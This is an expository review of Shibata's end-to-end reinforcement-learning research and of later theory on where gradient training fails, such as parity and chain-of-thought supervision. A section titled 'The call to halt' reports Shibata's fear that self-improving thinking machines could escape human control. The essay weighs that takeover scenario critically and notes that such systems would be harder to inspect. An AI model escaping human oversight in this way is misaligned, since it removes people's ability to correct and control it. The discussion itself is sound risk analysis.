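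Some of the hidden units came to represent the object's colour more or less independently of the filter. Shibata and Kurizaki tested this by adding new output units and training them, with the correct answers supplied, to output the object's colour from images without filters. When they then put a filter over the image, the output was still very close to the object's true colour. Since the new units had been trained without filters, the correction most likely came from what the network had learned while moving objects around.

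This is better evidence than good behaviour alone, because the researchers checked for the function with a second task that the network had not originally trained on. It also partly answers Brooks, since nobody wrote a rule for correcting colours. The researchers did choose to vary the filter at random, which made ignoring it useful, and Brooks would count that choice as a human contribution too. But a random filter is easy to produce, and it took far less knowledge of colour vision than a correction rule would have.

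Shibata also claims that a controller does not need a planned path to follow. Shibata, Sugisaka and Ito (2000) tested this in *Hand Reaching Movement Acquired through Reinforcement Learning* by training a network to control a two-link arm. The network received visual signals and the angles and speeds of the joints, and it set the turning force for each joint. It was rewarded only when the hand reached the target. When people reach, the hand moves in a nearly straight line, speeding up and then slowing down smoothly. The network's movements were "somewhat similar", with some exceptions, even though nobody had supplied a path. In later work the group applied an external force to the arm. The network adapted to the force, and its movements showed an after-effect.

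The resemblance to human movement shows that such paths can arise without a planner, but the human brain may still have one, since a system that plans smooth, straight paths would produce the same movements.

### Transfer between sensors and motors

Most of the experiments tested a network on the task it had trained on. A 2006 experiment came closer to testing generality by examining whether learning in one situation would speed up learning in another. The agent had two kinds of sensor and two kinds of motor, and could do the same task with any of the four pairings. Shibata reports that after learning three of them, it learned the fourth "drastically" faster.

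The agent has two sensors, A and B, and two motors, 1 and 2. After learning the combinations A1, A2 and B1, it has used sensor B and motor 2, but never together. It could learn B2 quickly if its hidden layer represented the situation the same way whichever sensor supplied the information. Shibata and Ito (2007), in *Adaptive Space Reconstruction on Hidden Layer and Knowledge Transfer*, propose that such a shared representation might form because, when two training examples are similar, learning tends to make the hidden activity they produce more similar too. A simulation with random sets of inputs and outputs supported this.

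If so, the network developed something like an interface between sensing and acting without a designer specifying it. This is important for Shibata's argument because reusable parts are one of the main attractions of modules. The transfer was limited, though. The task stayed the same, every sensor and motor was already familiar, and the agent still needed some practice with the new pairing.

### What the recurrent networks could remember

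In the memory tasks, agents had to notice a piece of information, remember it and act on it later, guided by little more than a reward at each goal and a punishment. In one of these tasks, an agent that got an unexpected result went back to check the previous stage, although nobody had trained it to. Other networks used real camera images and learned where to point the camera at the same time as they learned what a pattern meant or which word was in view. In the exploration tasks, agents looking for an ambiguous or invisible goal learned to search systematically, using past experience, instead of moving at random.

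The group made remembering easier by choosing the initial weights of the recurrent connections carefully. In a simplified, linear form, each step of a recurrent network is:

new activity = W × old activity + effect of the new input

Here W is a matrix, or table, of weights. If W is the identity matrix, each unit passes its activity to the next step unchanged, so the network keeps that activity until an input changes it. Shibata's group set the feedback weights so that the network behaved this way, or nearly so.

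The choice matters because the effect of W compounds with every step. If each step multiplies a trace by 0.5, only about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, it grows almost sixtyfold. With a factor of 1, it stays the same size. The error that training sends back through time is multiplied in the same way, so a network that starts near the identity can also learn from a mistake whose cause was many steps earlier.

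The ability to hold information was therefore largely present from the start. The network learned what to hold and how to use it, a substantial achievement, since an engineer would make both decisions in a designed system. But "memory emerged" overstates it a little. The starting weights are a widely useful human contribution, like convolution, because they help with any task that involves a delay and contain no information about a particular task.

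In the selective attention experiment, the network saw an image and then a pattern, and the image determined which area of the pattern it had to classify. The network learned to do this without any special structure for attention. The group did not use temporal-difference learning, and no critic estimated values along the way. The network received a signal only for whether its final classification was right, and it output a category rather than a movement. The experiment therefore supports the idea that attention can form without a module for it, but it is not an example of the full method Shibata recommends, which runs from sensors to motors and uses learned values.

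### Signals between agents

*Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (Shibata, 2017) describes three communication experiments in which several networks learned independently. Nobody told the agents what to communicate, and the rewards depended only on what they did as a result of the communication.

The first experiment, from 1999, was about avoiding collisions. A program picked four agents out of eight, placed them at the entrances to four paths, and gave them three rounds in which each could send a signal of 1 or −1 to the whole group. Each agent then chose one of two ways to go, and neighbours who chose the same way collided. The agents could not tell who had sent which signal, or which agents were present. After training, every possible group of four got through safely. The agents had learned to use the signal 1 to request one of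 the two ways, and they sometimes changed their signals when requests conflicted. They also came to differ in how readily they gave in. Shibata calls one of them stubborn and another indecisive, although all eight had the same kind of network and differed at first only in their random weights. These differences are useful because agents that all gave in at the same moment could end up in conflict again.

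In the second experiment, from 2005, a sender could see where a receiver was on a ring but could not move. It sent two signals in a row, each with any value in a continuous range, and the receiver then had to reach the sender in a single move. The pair succeeded, using signals that looked irregular. When the researchers added noise during training, the signals became almost binary and together worked as a two-bit code for which quarter of the ring the receiver was in. Shibata sees this as a hint of how symbols might arise, but doubts that noise alone can explain why language is made of discrete units. The doubt is justified, because the code had four messages and no way of combining them into new ones.

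In the third, from 2011, a sender received 1,785 signals from a camera above a real robot and played two sounds through a loudspeaker. A receiver picked up the sounds with a microphone and turned the robot's wheels. Both agents received a reward when the robot reached a red area. This is a small example of grounding in Harnad's sense, because the camera and wheels connected the sounds to the world.

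But the researchers had difficulty getting the pair to learn this from scratch, so they first trained the sender to drive the robot directly from the images. They then used its hidden weights as the starting point for learning to communicate. After this, the robot reached the goal from any starting position. The sender's initial training was still a kind of end-to-end learning, but a person had to see that the whole problem was too hard to learn at once and find an easier one to start with.

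### Separate networks and simple tasks

The group used much the same approach for nearly twenty years on tasks as different as pushing a box and agreeing on a signal. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning with a neural network is a general method, but it is not evidence for a general agent, because the group demonstrated the functions in separate tasks. None of the experiments shows what would happen if one network learned all these tasks. The skills might help each other, as the sensor and motor pairings did, or training on one task might damage what the network had learned on another.

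Even the general method varied from task to task. The researchers used Q-learning when the agent chose among a few actions, an actor-critic when it produced continuous movements, and Actor-Q when it had to do both. They decided whether the network needed recurrent connections, and therefore whether the task needed memory. They also decided what earned a reward and what kinds of action were available. In the capture task, for instance, they gave the agent a "capture" action, so it had to discover when to use it but not that catching things was possible.

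In the 2017 paper, Shibata acknowledges that the group had examined each of the dynamic functions in "a very simple task" and that thinking had not yet emerged. *Challenge toward seeing how far the emergence of higher functions can be* (Shibata, 2009), an earlier progress report in Japanese, says that symbols, memory and abstraction had appeared in "toy problems".

The simplicity of these tasks matters because an agent that starts with random weights has to succeed by accident before it can learn from success. A robot moving about near a box will bump into it now and then, and an agent with only two actions will sometimes choose "capture" at the right moment. Each accident makes the next success a little more likely. Accidental success is very rare in a task that takes many correct steps in a row and gives no reward until the last one. With two choices at each step, an agent acting at random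 gets three steps right about once in 8 attempts, but twenty only about once in a million.

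## The function that did not emerge: thinking

Shibata's group had difficulty with long chains of steps when it tried to produce thinking. In 2017 Shibata said that neither "thinking" nor "symbol processing" had emerged, partly because both need an internal state that changes several times in a row.

Shibata and Goto (2017), in *New Reinforcement Learning Using a Chaotic Neural Network for Emergence of "Thinking"*, point out that people can think with their eyes and ears closed, and that their thoughts are not in random order. Thinking in this sense is a chain of rational internal steps that needs no outside trigger. This definition leaves out much of what philosophers mean by thinking, such as holding beliefs that can be true or false, but researchers can use it to decide what to look for inside a network.

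### Holding a state and leaving it

Memory requires less than this. A network can remember a signal if its activity settles into a pattern and returns to it after small disturbances, like a marble in a bowl. Such a pattern is called a fixed-point attractor. The group's starting weights were close to the identity matrix, which made an attractor fairly easy to achieve.

Thinking requires a network to move through a series of stable states, holding each one for a while and then switching to the right next one without external input. The network gets stuck if a state is too stable, and leaves too early or for the wrong state if it isn't stable enough. Training has to find weights that allow both holding and switching, and initial weights that keep activity in place don't help with switching.

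The group also tried tasks in which the surroundings helped bring about changes of state. Samsudin, Sawatsubashi and Shibata (2012), in *Emergence of Multi-step Discrete State Transition through Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network on a task with two switches, using only rewards and punishments. Two types of hidden unit came to represent the two changes of state. When the agent got no reward at the goal, it repeated its behaviour.

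In the more ambitious multi-room task, an agent had to push a button to open a door, go through to the next room and do the same again. *Emergence of Discrete and Abstract State Representation through Reinforcement Learning* (Sawatsubashi, Samusudin and Shibata, 2013) describes a version with a reward in the third room. Two hidden units took on distinct states that did not depend on which doors opened. The researchers also tried separate networks for choosing between actions and for controlling movement, and the results suggested that these states had formed to help with the choice of action.

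*Exploration of a Breakthrough Technology for Emergence of Symbol Processing* (Shibata, 2014), a final report on a research grant, describes a version with four rooms. The network received 11 signals, which gave the distances to the walls in eight directions and the position of the button. Some hidden units switched sharply when a door opened or the agent entered a new room, although the sensor signals varied continuously. This still happened when the researchers added 39 inputs that changed randomly at every step. The trained agent could also get through more than 20 rooms without further training.

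That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because every room calls for the same cycle of pushing the button and leaving by the open door. An agent that has learned the cycle can repeat it for as long as there are rooms, without putting together a longer chain of different steps. The sensors also register each open door and each new room, so the internal changes had outside triggers.

Even so, the agent needed a lot of help. The researchers first rewarded it for reaching the second room, then the third, then the fourth. When they replaced the 11 signals with camera images in a robot simulator, the agent learned only to push the first button. Shibata and Goto later wrote that a large change of internal state had appeared "in some degree", but that the learning was very difficult. (The next section looks at why problems with several steps resist this kind of training.)

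The same grant paid for a simpler test, producing a steady rhythm. A network had to turn a wheel at a fixed rate, which requires activity that never settles. Some networks formed oscillators, but training often failed, and the networks that succeeded covered only a narrow range of speeds.

Shibata also considered a route to thinking through language. Logical thought seems to be verbal, so it might be communication that people address to themselves. The group therefore trained a sender to tell a receiver how an object was moving. The pair could not learn this from scratch, so the researchers first trained the sender alone to move its sensor and recognise the motion. In the harder version of the task, later training in communication destroyed the sensor movements the sender had learned. The researchers prevented this by giving movement and signalling separate networks, or by freezing the weights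 up to the hidden layer. Both remedies bring back some of the division into parts that Shibata wanted to avoid.

Shibata acknowledges in the 2014 report that even these toy problems took a very long time to learn, and concludes that the project found no clear breakthrough, because the gap to human higher functions is far too large.

### Exploration that grows into thinking

By 2015 Shibata planned instead to start with a network whose activity never settles down. *Reinforcement Learning based on Internal-Dynamics-Derived Exploration Using a Chaotic Neural Network* (Shibata and Sakashita, 2015) proposed that an agent's exploration early in training could itself develop into thinking.

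In ordinary reinforcement learning, the network works out an action and a separate program then adds randomness to it. Shibata and Goto find this unlike what people do. Somebody at a fork in the road wonders whether to go left or right, and may think that one path looks rougher while the other seems to lead away from the destination. They don't move their arms at random. This wondering is part of the process that produces the decision, and one could call it exploration or thinking.

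The group used chaos to put exploration inside the network. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its state grow quickly, so its behaviour looks random. A recurrent network behaves this way if its feedback weights are large and random. Some chaotic networks show "chaotic itinerancy", in which activity stays near one remembered pattern for a while and then moves to another. This is the combination of holding a state and leaving it that was so hard to train. If chaos provides this from the start, learning only has to make the network visit the patterns in a sensible order.

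Shibata and Goto hoped that such a network would follow learned paths in familiar situations, explore where the paths branch, and fall back on near-random activity in unknown ones until it found something familiar. An occasional jump between two learned paths would count as a flash of inspiration. They cite a report that activity in the smell-processing part of a rabbit's brain becomes chaotic when the rabbit encounters a new smell.

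The example of the fork is a good reason to put exploration inside the network, but it doesn't show that the exploration has to be chaotic, since a programmer could add random numbers to the hidden units instead. Chaotic irregularity does come from the weights, though, so training can in principle reshape it in detail. A larger gap in the argument is that regular activity need not be rational. A clock, for example, is perfectly regular and does not think. Shibata accepts that becoming less irregular is only a necessary condition for becoming more rational. Whatever else rationality requires has to come from the reward, and a chain of internal steps may bring no reward until it is complete.

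Work on other kinds of training gives the plan some support. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes chaotic activity as rich and promising for learning but hard to control. It reports an experiment in which networks that started with stronger chaos learned faster and more accurately, as long as training could still suppress the chaos. This suggests that chaos can be a good starting point for learning, but not that it leads to thought.

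### The obstacle task

In 2017 Shibata and Goto tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two visual sensors with 72 cells each, one for the goal and one for the obstacle, supplied 144 inputs. The actor was a chaotic network with 100 hidden units, and the critic was an ordinary layered network with 10. The robot received a reward at the goal and a small penalty for a collision.

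Without added noise, the usual learning rule no longer works, because it compares the noise with the result that followed. The researchers instead gave each connection a "causality trace", a running record of its input that changes only when the receiving unit's output changes:

new trace = (1 − |change in output|) × old trace + change in output × input

Each weight then changes in proportion to the TD error times the trace. If a unit's output rises and the outcome is better than expected, the rule strengthens the connections whose inputs were active during the rise.

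At first, the robot wandered almost at random. After training, it reached the goal and avoided the obstacle, and it explored less, although nobody had reduced its exploration by hand. To check whether the system was still chaotic, the researchers made a small change to the hidden units and measured whether the resulting difference grew or shrank by the next step. The average logarithm of this growth, a Lyapunov exponent, fell during training but stayed above zero, which means that small differences still grew on average.

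Shibata and Goto say that this "cannot be called 'thinking' yet". The robot sometimes changed direction suddenly for no apparent reason, and many hidden units got stuck near their highest or lowest values. More seriously, Shibata and Goto trained only the weights into and out of the hidden layer. They left the feedback weights, which generate the chaos, at their random starting values because training them did not work well. The hypothesis is that learning turns chaotic activity into orderly chains, but here learning could not change the main source of that activity.

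*From "Exploration" To "Thinking"*, Shibata's entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, reports that the 2015–2020 project did not reach its goal of "primitive thinking". The part of the hypothesis about exploration has had more success. In *Chaos-based reinforcement learning with TD3*, Matsuki, Sakemi and Aihara (2024) combined internal chaos with TD3, an established algorithm for continuous actions, and again the agent could explore without added noise.

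### Learning the flow instead of the output

By 2025 Shibata had retired early from the university and was working as an independent researcher. Shibata (2025), in *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors*, presents a method that does train the feedback weights. Ordinary training moves the network's output towards a better value at each moment. Dynamic Reinforcement Learning changes how strongly each unit reacts to small differences in its input, a quantity that Shibata calls sensitivity:

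sensitivity = slope of the unit's response × length of its weight vector

After a positive TD error, the rule lowers the units' sensitivity, so nearby states converge and the agent is more likely to repeat what it just did. After a negative one, it raises their sensitivity, so nearby states spread apart and the agent tries other things. A second rule raises a unit's sensitivity whenever its average sensitivity drops too low, which keeps the network from settling down completely. Neither rule requires sending errors back through time, though the critic still learned in the ordinary way.

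Shibata tested the method on two small simulated tasks, with 40 runs for each way of training. In the navigation task, an agent had to visit one invisible place and then another, so it had to remember whether it had reached the first. Dynamic Reinforcement Learning succeeded in 36 of 40 runs, while a simple conventional method succeeded in about 40%. When the conventional method also used the rule against low sensitivity, it succeeded in 36 runs too. The higher success rate therefore came from keeping the units sensitive. The new method still needed only about an eighth of the computation to train the actor.

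Its other advantage was that it recovered quickly from changes. In the second task, the agent pushed and pulled a slider to turn a wheel, and received a reward for each turn in one direction and a penalty for each turn in the other. After 5,000 episodes, Shibata swapped the reward and the penalty. Within 200 episodes, the agent was on average turning the wheel in the newly rewarded direction, considerably sooner than with the conventional method. The navigation agent also recovered quickly after Shibata swapped its two motor outputs at episode 20,000. In ten sample episodes just after the swap, the conventional agent ended up in a corner of the field eight times. The new agent never did, because repeated worse-than-expected results had made its behaviour irregular again.

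This ability is useful, and the agent did not have to be told that its world had changed. But Shibata deliberately compared the method only with a simple conventional learner, so it is unclear how it compares with current algorithms, some of which also adjust their own exploration. Learning was unstable, with sudden drops in performance. The navigation agent tended to move diagonally because its outputs kept hitting their limits, and it took longer paths in tests because its exploration could not be switched off. The method also has many settings, and Shibata's 2020 iMac was not powerful enough to tune them systematically.

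The wheel task produced something like the internal rhythm that had been hard to train ten years earlier. After training, some hidden units went through an almost regular cycle, and the agent kept the wheel turning although its sensors registered only four points in each rotation. Shibata writes that he has yet to accept any of the functions obtained so far, including this one, as thinking, and that the paper "could not clearly show its critical advantages" in this respect.

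Shibata now also believes that combining the method with a language model is "essential" for thinking. He suggests that language models excel at the verbal part of thinking but lack the ability to depart from common sense without becoming incoherent, and that exploration could supply it. The studies he cites for this weakness tested early models, which later ones have surpassed.

This is a notable change from Shibata's 2017 position. A language model learns first from text that people wrote, and such models have since learned to reason without a path from sensors to motors. Shibata does not say how to join the two systems. If they stayed separate, somebody would have to decide what passes between them, which was his original objection to modules. Training them together would avoid this, but the result would still depend on an enormous amount of human-written text.

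### The call to halt

At the start of the 2025 paper, Shibata asks other researchers not to advance Dynamic Reinforcement Learning, and developers not to build software libraries for it, at least until people reach a consensus on the matter. He also withholds his own ideas for solving some of the method's remaining problems.

Shibata argues that if the method achieved its aim, machines would think on their own and discover things that people cannot understand. Once they could design more intelligent versions of themselves, their progress would escape human control, and stopping the research would no longer help. He asks readers to picture superintelligent drones and humanoid robots hunting people, and sees no way to guarantee that this will never happen. He adds that nations find it very hard to give up a powerful weapon, such as nuclear weapons, once they have begun to develop it. He concludes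 that the research should stop while it is still "taking baby steps".

Shibata concedes that such worries must seem presumptuous at this stage, and the experiments give little reason to think that this method is dangerous. The danger depends on exploration growing into thinking, which has not happened in the ten years since he proposed it. The argument about timing is stronger, because it holds even if the method is not yet dangerous. But it would apply to any early research that might lead to machines that think for themselves, and Shibata gives only his own expectations as a reason to single out this work.

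He admits that publishing the method while asking others not to pursue it is "a major contradiction". He argues that somebody else would eventually do the same research, and that researchers are often the first to see the risks of their work and should raise them. The first argument weakens his request, because a voluntary halt would at most delay a method that others will develop anyway. If a halt could work, publishing the equations and settings makes it harder to keep, and he could have given the warning without them.

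The paper also extends Shibata's view that functions are labels. A person looking at a picture of a room may wonder whether it is day or night and what kind of people live there, and it is hard to say whether this is recognition or thinking. Shibata now suggests that "exploration" and "thinking" describe tendencies of the whole process, including perception and movement, to be more irregular or more rational respectively, rather than separate parts of it.

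Shibata does not connect this view to the call to halt, but it implies that control is harder. The builder of a modular robot can inspect the planner or leave it out. If thinking is a tendency of the whole network, there is no separate part to remove or to check for signs that thinking has begun. A restriction would then have to apply to the learning method or to the trained system as a whole.

The group's own experiments suggest that a function can be spread through a network and still leave traces that people can find. In the multi-room task, two hidden units had states that the researchers could identify, and in the colour experiment they could read an object's true colour from the hidden layer. For thinking, though, nobody in the group has yet described what to look for beyond a change in irregularity. The Lyapunov exponent measures that change, but it would also fall if the network were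 merely settling into a habit.

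## Two small problems on which end-to-end training breaks down

Shibata's group had difficulty with long chains of steps in tasks where many things could go wrong at once. Within two months of Shibata's 2017 paper, two other papers reported similar difficulty on problems small enough to analyse. In most of their experiments, the network was given the correct final answer to every training example, so it did not have to find success by chance, but training still failed.

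### Parity

The parity of a set of bits is whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose a secret subset of positions at random and trained a network to predict the parity of the bits in those positions. If the subset is positions 1, 3 and 4, the string 1011 has a 1 in all three, so the answer is odd. Changing the second bit makes no difference, but changing any one of the other bits flips the answer.

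The network had one hidden layer with ten units for each input bit, more than enough to represent any parity. Learning became harder as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

A learner that has almost found the secret subset predicts no better than one that guesses at random. Suppose the subset has 15 positions and the learner has found 14 of them. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the learner's predictions are right exactly half the time. The same is true for any wrong subset, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible strings.

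Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a theorem about gradients. Take a network with any fixed weights, and compare the gradients it would get from each of the possible secret subsets. If these gradients are nearly identical, the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is the right one. For any collection of candidate functions that are uncorrelated with one another, as parities are, the theorem gives a limit:

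variance of the gradient across candidates ≤ G² / number of candidates

Here G² is a bound on how strongly the network's output reacts to small changes in its weights, squared and averaged over the inputs. The reason for the limit is easiest to see with squared error, where the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with those reactions. Uncorrelated targets behave like perpendicular directions, so, much as in the Pythagorean theorem, their squared correlations with the reactions add up to at most G². The average squared correlation per target therefore gets smaller as the number of candidates grows.

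With 30 inputs, there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, or about a billion, because each position is either in the subset or not. The gradient for the true subset typically differs from the average gradient by at most G divided by the square root of that number, or roughly G/33,000. Estimating the gradient from *n* random examples adds noise of up to about G/√*n*, so a program might have to average about a billion examples at every step for the difference to be as large as the noise. With 60 inputs, it would need about a billion billion.

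A bigger network doesn't help, because the limit holds for any network that gradient descent can train. The network's size affects the limit only through G, and a larger G increases the noise along with the signal.

The examples contain enough information to identify the secret subset, but that information is lost when a program averages them into a gradient. Each example is a linear equation about the subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. For 30 bits, a few dozen examples would be enough.

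### What the parity theorem proves

The theorem shows that the gradient carries little information about a randomly chosen target. To prove that learning fails, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also have to assume that every gradient contains a tiny, arbitrary error. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that they had therefore not proved that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on a few examples at a time, cannot learn parity. The right algorithm can reconstruct the secret subset from exact gradients on a list of random inputs.

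*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) showed how to build a network that learns parities efficiently by stochastic gradient descent. Its structure and starting weights are chosen so that the network carries out an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination as it trains. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), gradient descent can imitate any method of learning from examples if the gradients are precise enough relative to the number of examples in each average. Otherwise, it can use only averages and cannot learn parities.

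Parity is therefore not a counterexample to the possibility claim. But the workaround doesn't support the practical claim, because someone has to design an algorithm by hand and encode it in the starting weights.

The 2017 theorem also concerns a whole family of targets, and a single member of the family can be easy to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of *all* the inputs. It can read one bit at a time and flip a stored value whenever it meets a 1. But Shoshani and Shamir proved that a standard network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with added random noise, needs exponentially many steps to learn any particular parity over enough inputs, even the parity of all of them. With ordinary settings, the constants in their proof require hundreds of relevant inputs, so it explains the trend better than the failure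 at 30. The same function can therefore be easy or infeasible to learn, depending on the network structure the designer chooses before training.

### Counting sloping lines

Few robotics tasks resemble parity, because a hand that narrowly misses a ball has usually done something right. A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is closer to Shibata's concerns because it combines perception with a simple logical step. The network received a group of pictures, each 28 pixels square and containing one straight line that sloped up or down. It had to output whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Its first part, a convolutional network, turned each picture into a single score, and its second part combined the scores.

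End-to-end training, which used only the final answer, worked for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. The comparison network had the same two-part design, but the researchers also trained its first part on the correct slope of each picture. It reached a good solution within 2,500 steps, and adding pictures did not prevent this.

Each half of the task is easy to learn by itself. With three pictures there are only eight combinations of slopes, and recognising a slope is simple for a convolutional network. But the final answer rewards progress on slopes only if nearly all of them are right. Suppose that early in training the first part gets 55% of slopes right, and that the second part already combines them perfectly. The final answer is then right this often:

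| Pictures | Correct final answers | Examples needed to notice the difference from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | about a hundred |
| 2 | 50.5% | about ten thousand |
| 3 | 50.05% | about a million |

In reality the second part also starts out untrained, which makes things worse.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a similar exponential decline for an idealised version of the task. They also measured the real network at the start of training and found that with three or more pictures, the useful signal in the gradient was tiny compared with the noise. Helpful changes to the network existed, but the noise hid them. They therefore reject other researchers' explanation for a similar failure, that the network gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error.

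The exact point of failure probably depends on the details. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't imply that training should fail at three pictures. Training might succeed with four on another network, but a steep exponential decline would presumably make it fail soon afterwards.

The comparison also doesn't justify the kind of modules Shibata criticises. The researchers supplied labels for slope, an intermediate result, and the network learned the rest without a hand-built slope detector. But they had to know that slope was the thing to label, and it is much harder to know what the intermediate results should be in a task such as thinking.

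Another experiment in the same paper shows how much structure can help without extra labels. A network received the heights of a jagged line at 100 points and had to work out where it bent. With a fully connected layer, the number of training steps needed for a line of *n* points grew at least as fast as *n*^3.5. A convolutional layer reduced this to about *n*³, and rescaling its inputs removed the dependence on *n*. A deeper network without these changes still missed the fine detail at the bends.

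### Stacking trivial modules

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, asked whether end-to-end training would still work as networks gained more parts. His test module receives one of ten numbers, passes it through four hidden units and should output the same number. It has 94 weights and learns this easily when trained alone.

Glasmachers then connected several modules in a chain and trained the whole chain to copy its input. Each extra module multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not solved the task after a billion gradient computations, although the network had only 470 weights and ten examples to learn. When all the modules shared the same weights, training took even longer.

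He also put the modules on top of a standard network for recognising handwritten digits, which by itself got about 99.3% right:

| Extra modules | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 99.3% correct after a few passes through the data |
| 1 | Nearly 99% correct, with much more training |
| 2 | Network told all ten digits apart in 3 of 10 runs |
| 3 | Network told all ten digits apart in 1 of 10 runs |
| 4 | No learning at all |

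With four extra modules, even the layer next to the image stayed close to its random starting weights. Starting with well-trained image filters didn't help, even though training didn't destroy them. Glasmachers explains that the error has to pass back through every later module to reach an earlier one, and the later modules scramble it until they are trained.

This explanation is reasonable, but the choice of module probably made the problem much worse. The hidden units use the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. The output layer uses softmax, which turns its inputs into probabilities and has a slope of about 0.09 when all ten probabilities are near 0.1. Ignoring the weights, each module therefore multiplies the error signal by about 0.02 at most, and unless the weights compensate, the signal fades quickly as it travels back through the chain. Shibata's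 group avoided the same compounding by starting its recurrent networks near the identity matrix.

By 2017, engineers were already training networks of more than a hundred layers end to end, using remedies for fading signals such as hidden units with steeper slopes, better starting weights and shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. The tenfold growth is therefore a finding about one kind of module, not a general law of depth. Glasmachers's copying task would not be a fair test of shortcuts, though, because a shortcut straight from input to output already solves it.

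### Planning with an untrained model of the world

The last experiment in Glasmachers's paper, which doesn't depend on a deep stack, uses a simplified version of the board game RoboRally. A robot must plan five moves in advance and then carry them out. At each step it can go forward, turn left, turn right or wait. Some squares contain walls, a pit or a laser. Of the 1,024 possible plans, 25 reach the goal.

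The agent had two learning parts. A world model predicted where each move would take the robot and what reward would follow. An action selector chose the five moves by trying them out in the world model and adjusting them to increase the predicted reward. The robot then carried out the plan, and the world model learned from what happened.

After 10,000 rounds, the agent had succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53 it had settled on turning on the spot, which avoids penalties. Each part learned flawlessly when trained separately, the world model from random moves and the selector from a finished world model. When they were trained together, a poor world model could lead to cautious plans that never took the agent to the squares it needed to visit to improve the model.

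This is good evidence that parts which learn together can hinder each other's learning. It is weaker evidence against end-to-end learning in the strict sense, because only the selector was learning to maximise the reward, while the world model learned from the observed results of each move. The failure also resembles the usual exploration problem in reinforcement learning, and Glasmachers points out that simpler methods would solve the game easily. His remedy, training the world model on random moves first, works in a world of 24 states but would be very slow in a large one.

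Glasmachers calls the work mainly a position paper. Its central claim is that end-to-end learning in its current form cannot remain the only way to train networks, and he says this claim "necessarily remains unproven". He describes the examples as "somewhat contrived" and offers no general alternative. He hopes for training procedures that take a network's structure into account, perhaps with some end-to-end training as a part of them.

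### Supplying the steps

Later theory has concentrated on the extra labels that let the line-counting network learn. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that labels for the intermediate steps can make an unlearnable problem learnable. It splits the task of computing the parity of a secret subset of bits into a tree of two-bit parities. For a subset of four bits, the steps are the parity of the first pair, the parity of the second pair, and the parity of those two results.

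A recurrent network learns to output the steps in order. During training it always receives the correct results of the earlier steps, even if its own were wrong (teacher forcing). In use it relies on its own results, so mistakes can accumulate, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. Because each step combines only two earlier values, the number of training steps grows polynomially with the length of the string instead of exponentially.

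Wies and colleagues tested this on a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It learned the task easily when given labels for the steps, but without them it learned nothing about 32-bit strings in more than two million training iterations. The 2017 failure was therefore not limited to small, older networks.

The proof also extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates, with the output of each gate serving as one labelled step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can learn some of these functions from final answers alone, whether or not it uses gradients. This limit is more serious than the parity theorem because no choice of starting weights can get around it. But whoever writes the step labels must already have the circuit, so the positive result offers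 little help with an ability that nobody understands, which is the case that interests Shibata.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) showed in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a small transformer can learn a secret parity in a single update when it is given the correct chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. The network had a built-in function for combining two bits, so it only had to learn which values to combine. When it had to work from its own steps during training, it still learned quickly, as long as the researchers added data that let it check whether those steps were sound.

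Labelled steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs, but this saving is much smaller. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) introduced a framework in which one fixed rule produces one symbol after another until it reaches an answer. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved for this framework that if the learner sees the whole chain, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the chain's length. If it sees only the final symbol, the number can grow with the length, but at most in proportion to it.

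So a chain a hundred times longer needs at most about a hundred times as many examples. Any exponential difficulty must come from the computation needed to find the rule, as it does with parity. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a matching result for learners that receive feedback after each prediction. Even for simple linear rules, learning from feedback on the final symbol alone can face a computational obstacle that feedback on the whole chain removes.

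### Reward for the final answer alone

Shibata hoped that reward would make a teacher unnecessary. Recent work has tested this directly by checking whether a network can find the steps when it is rewarded only for the final answer.

One obstacle is again that lucky guesses are rare. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analysed a simplified language model that has had some training and now learns from rewards. If the model already produces the right answer one time in a hundred, it needs about a hundred attempts to get a success it can learn from. But they proved that on questions where it does no better than guessing, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking the answer after each symbol avoids this, because the model can then find the symbols one at a time. Such a check is a form of intermediate supervision,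 which relies on the designer's knowledge of the steps.

The first successes can come from demonstrations, even rare ones. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict text containing 50-bit strings and their parities. A quarter of the examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the model's most likely answer was still no better than a guess. The researchers then switched to rewarding correct final answers, and accuracy quickly rose to 100%.

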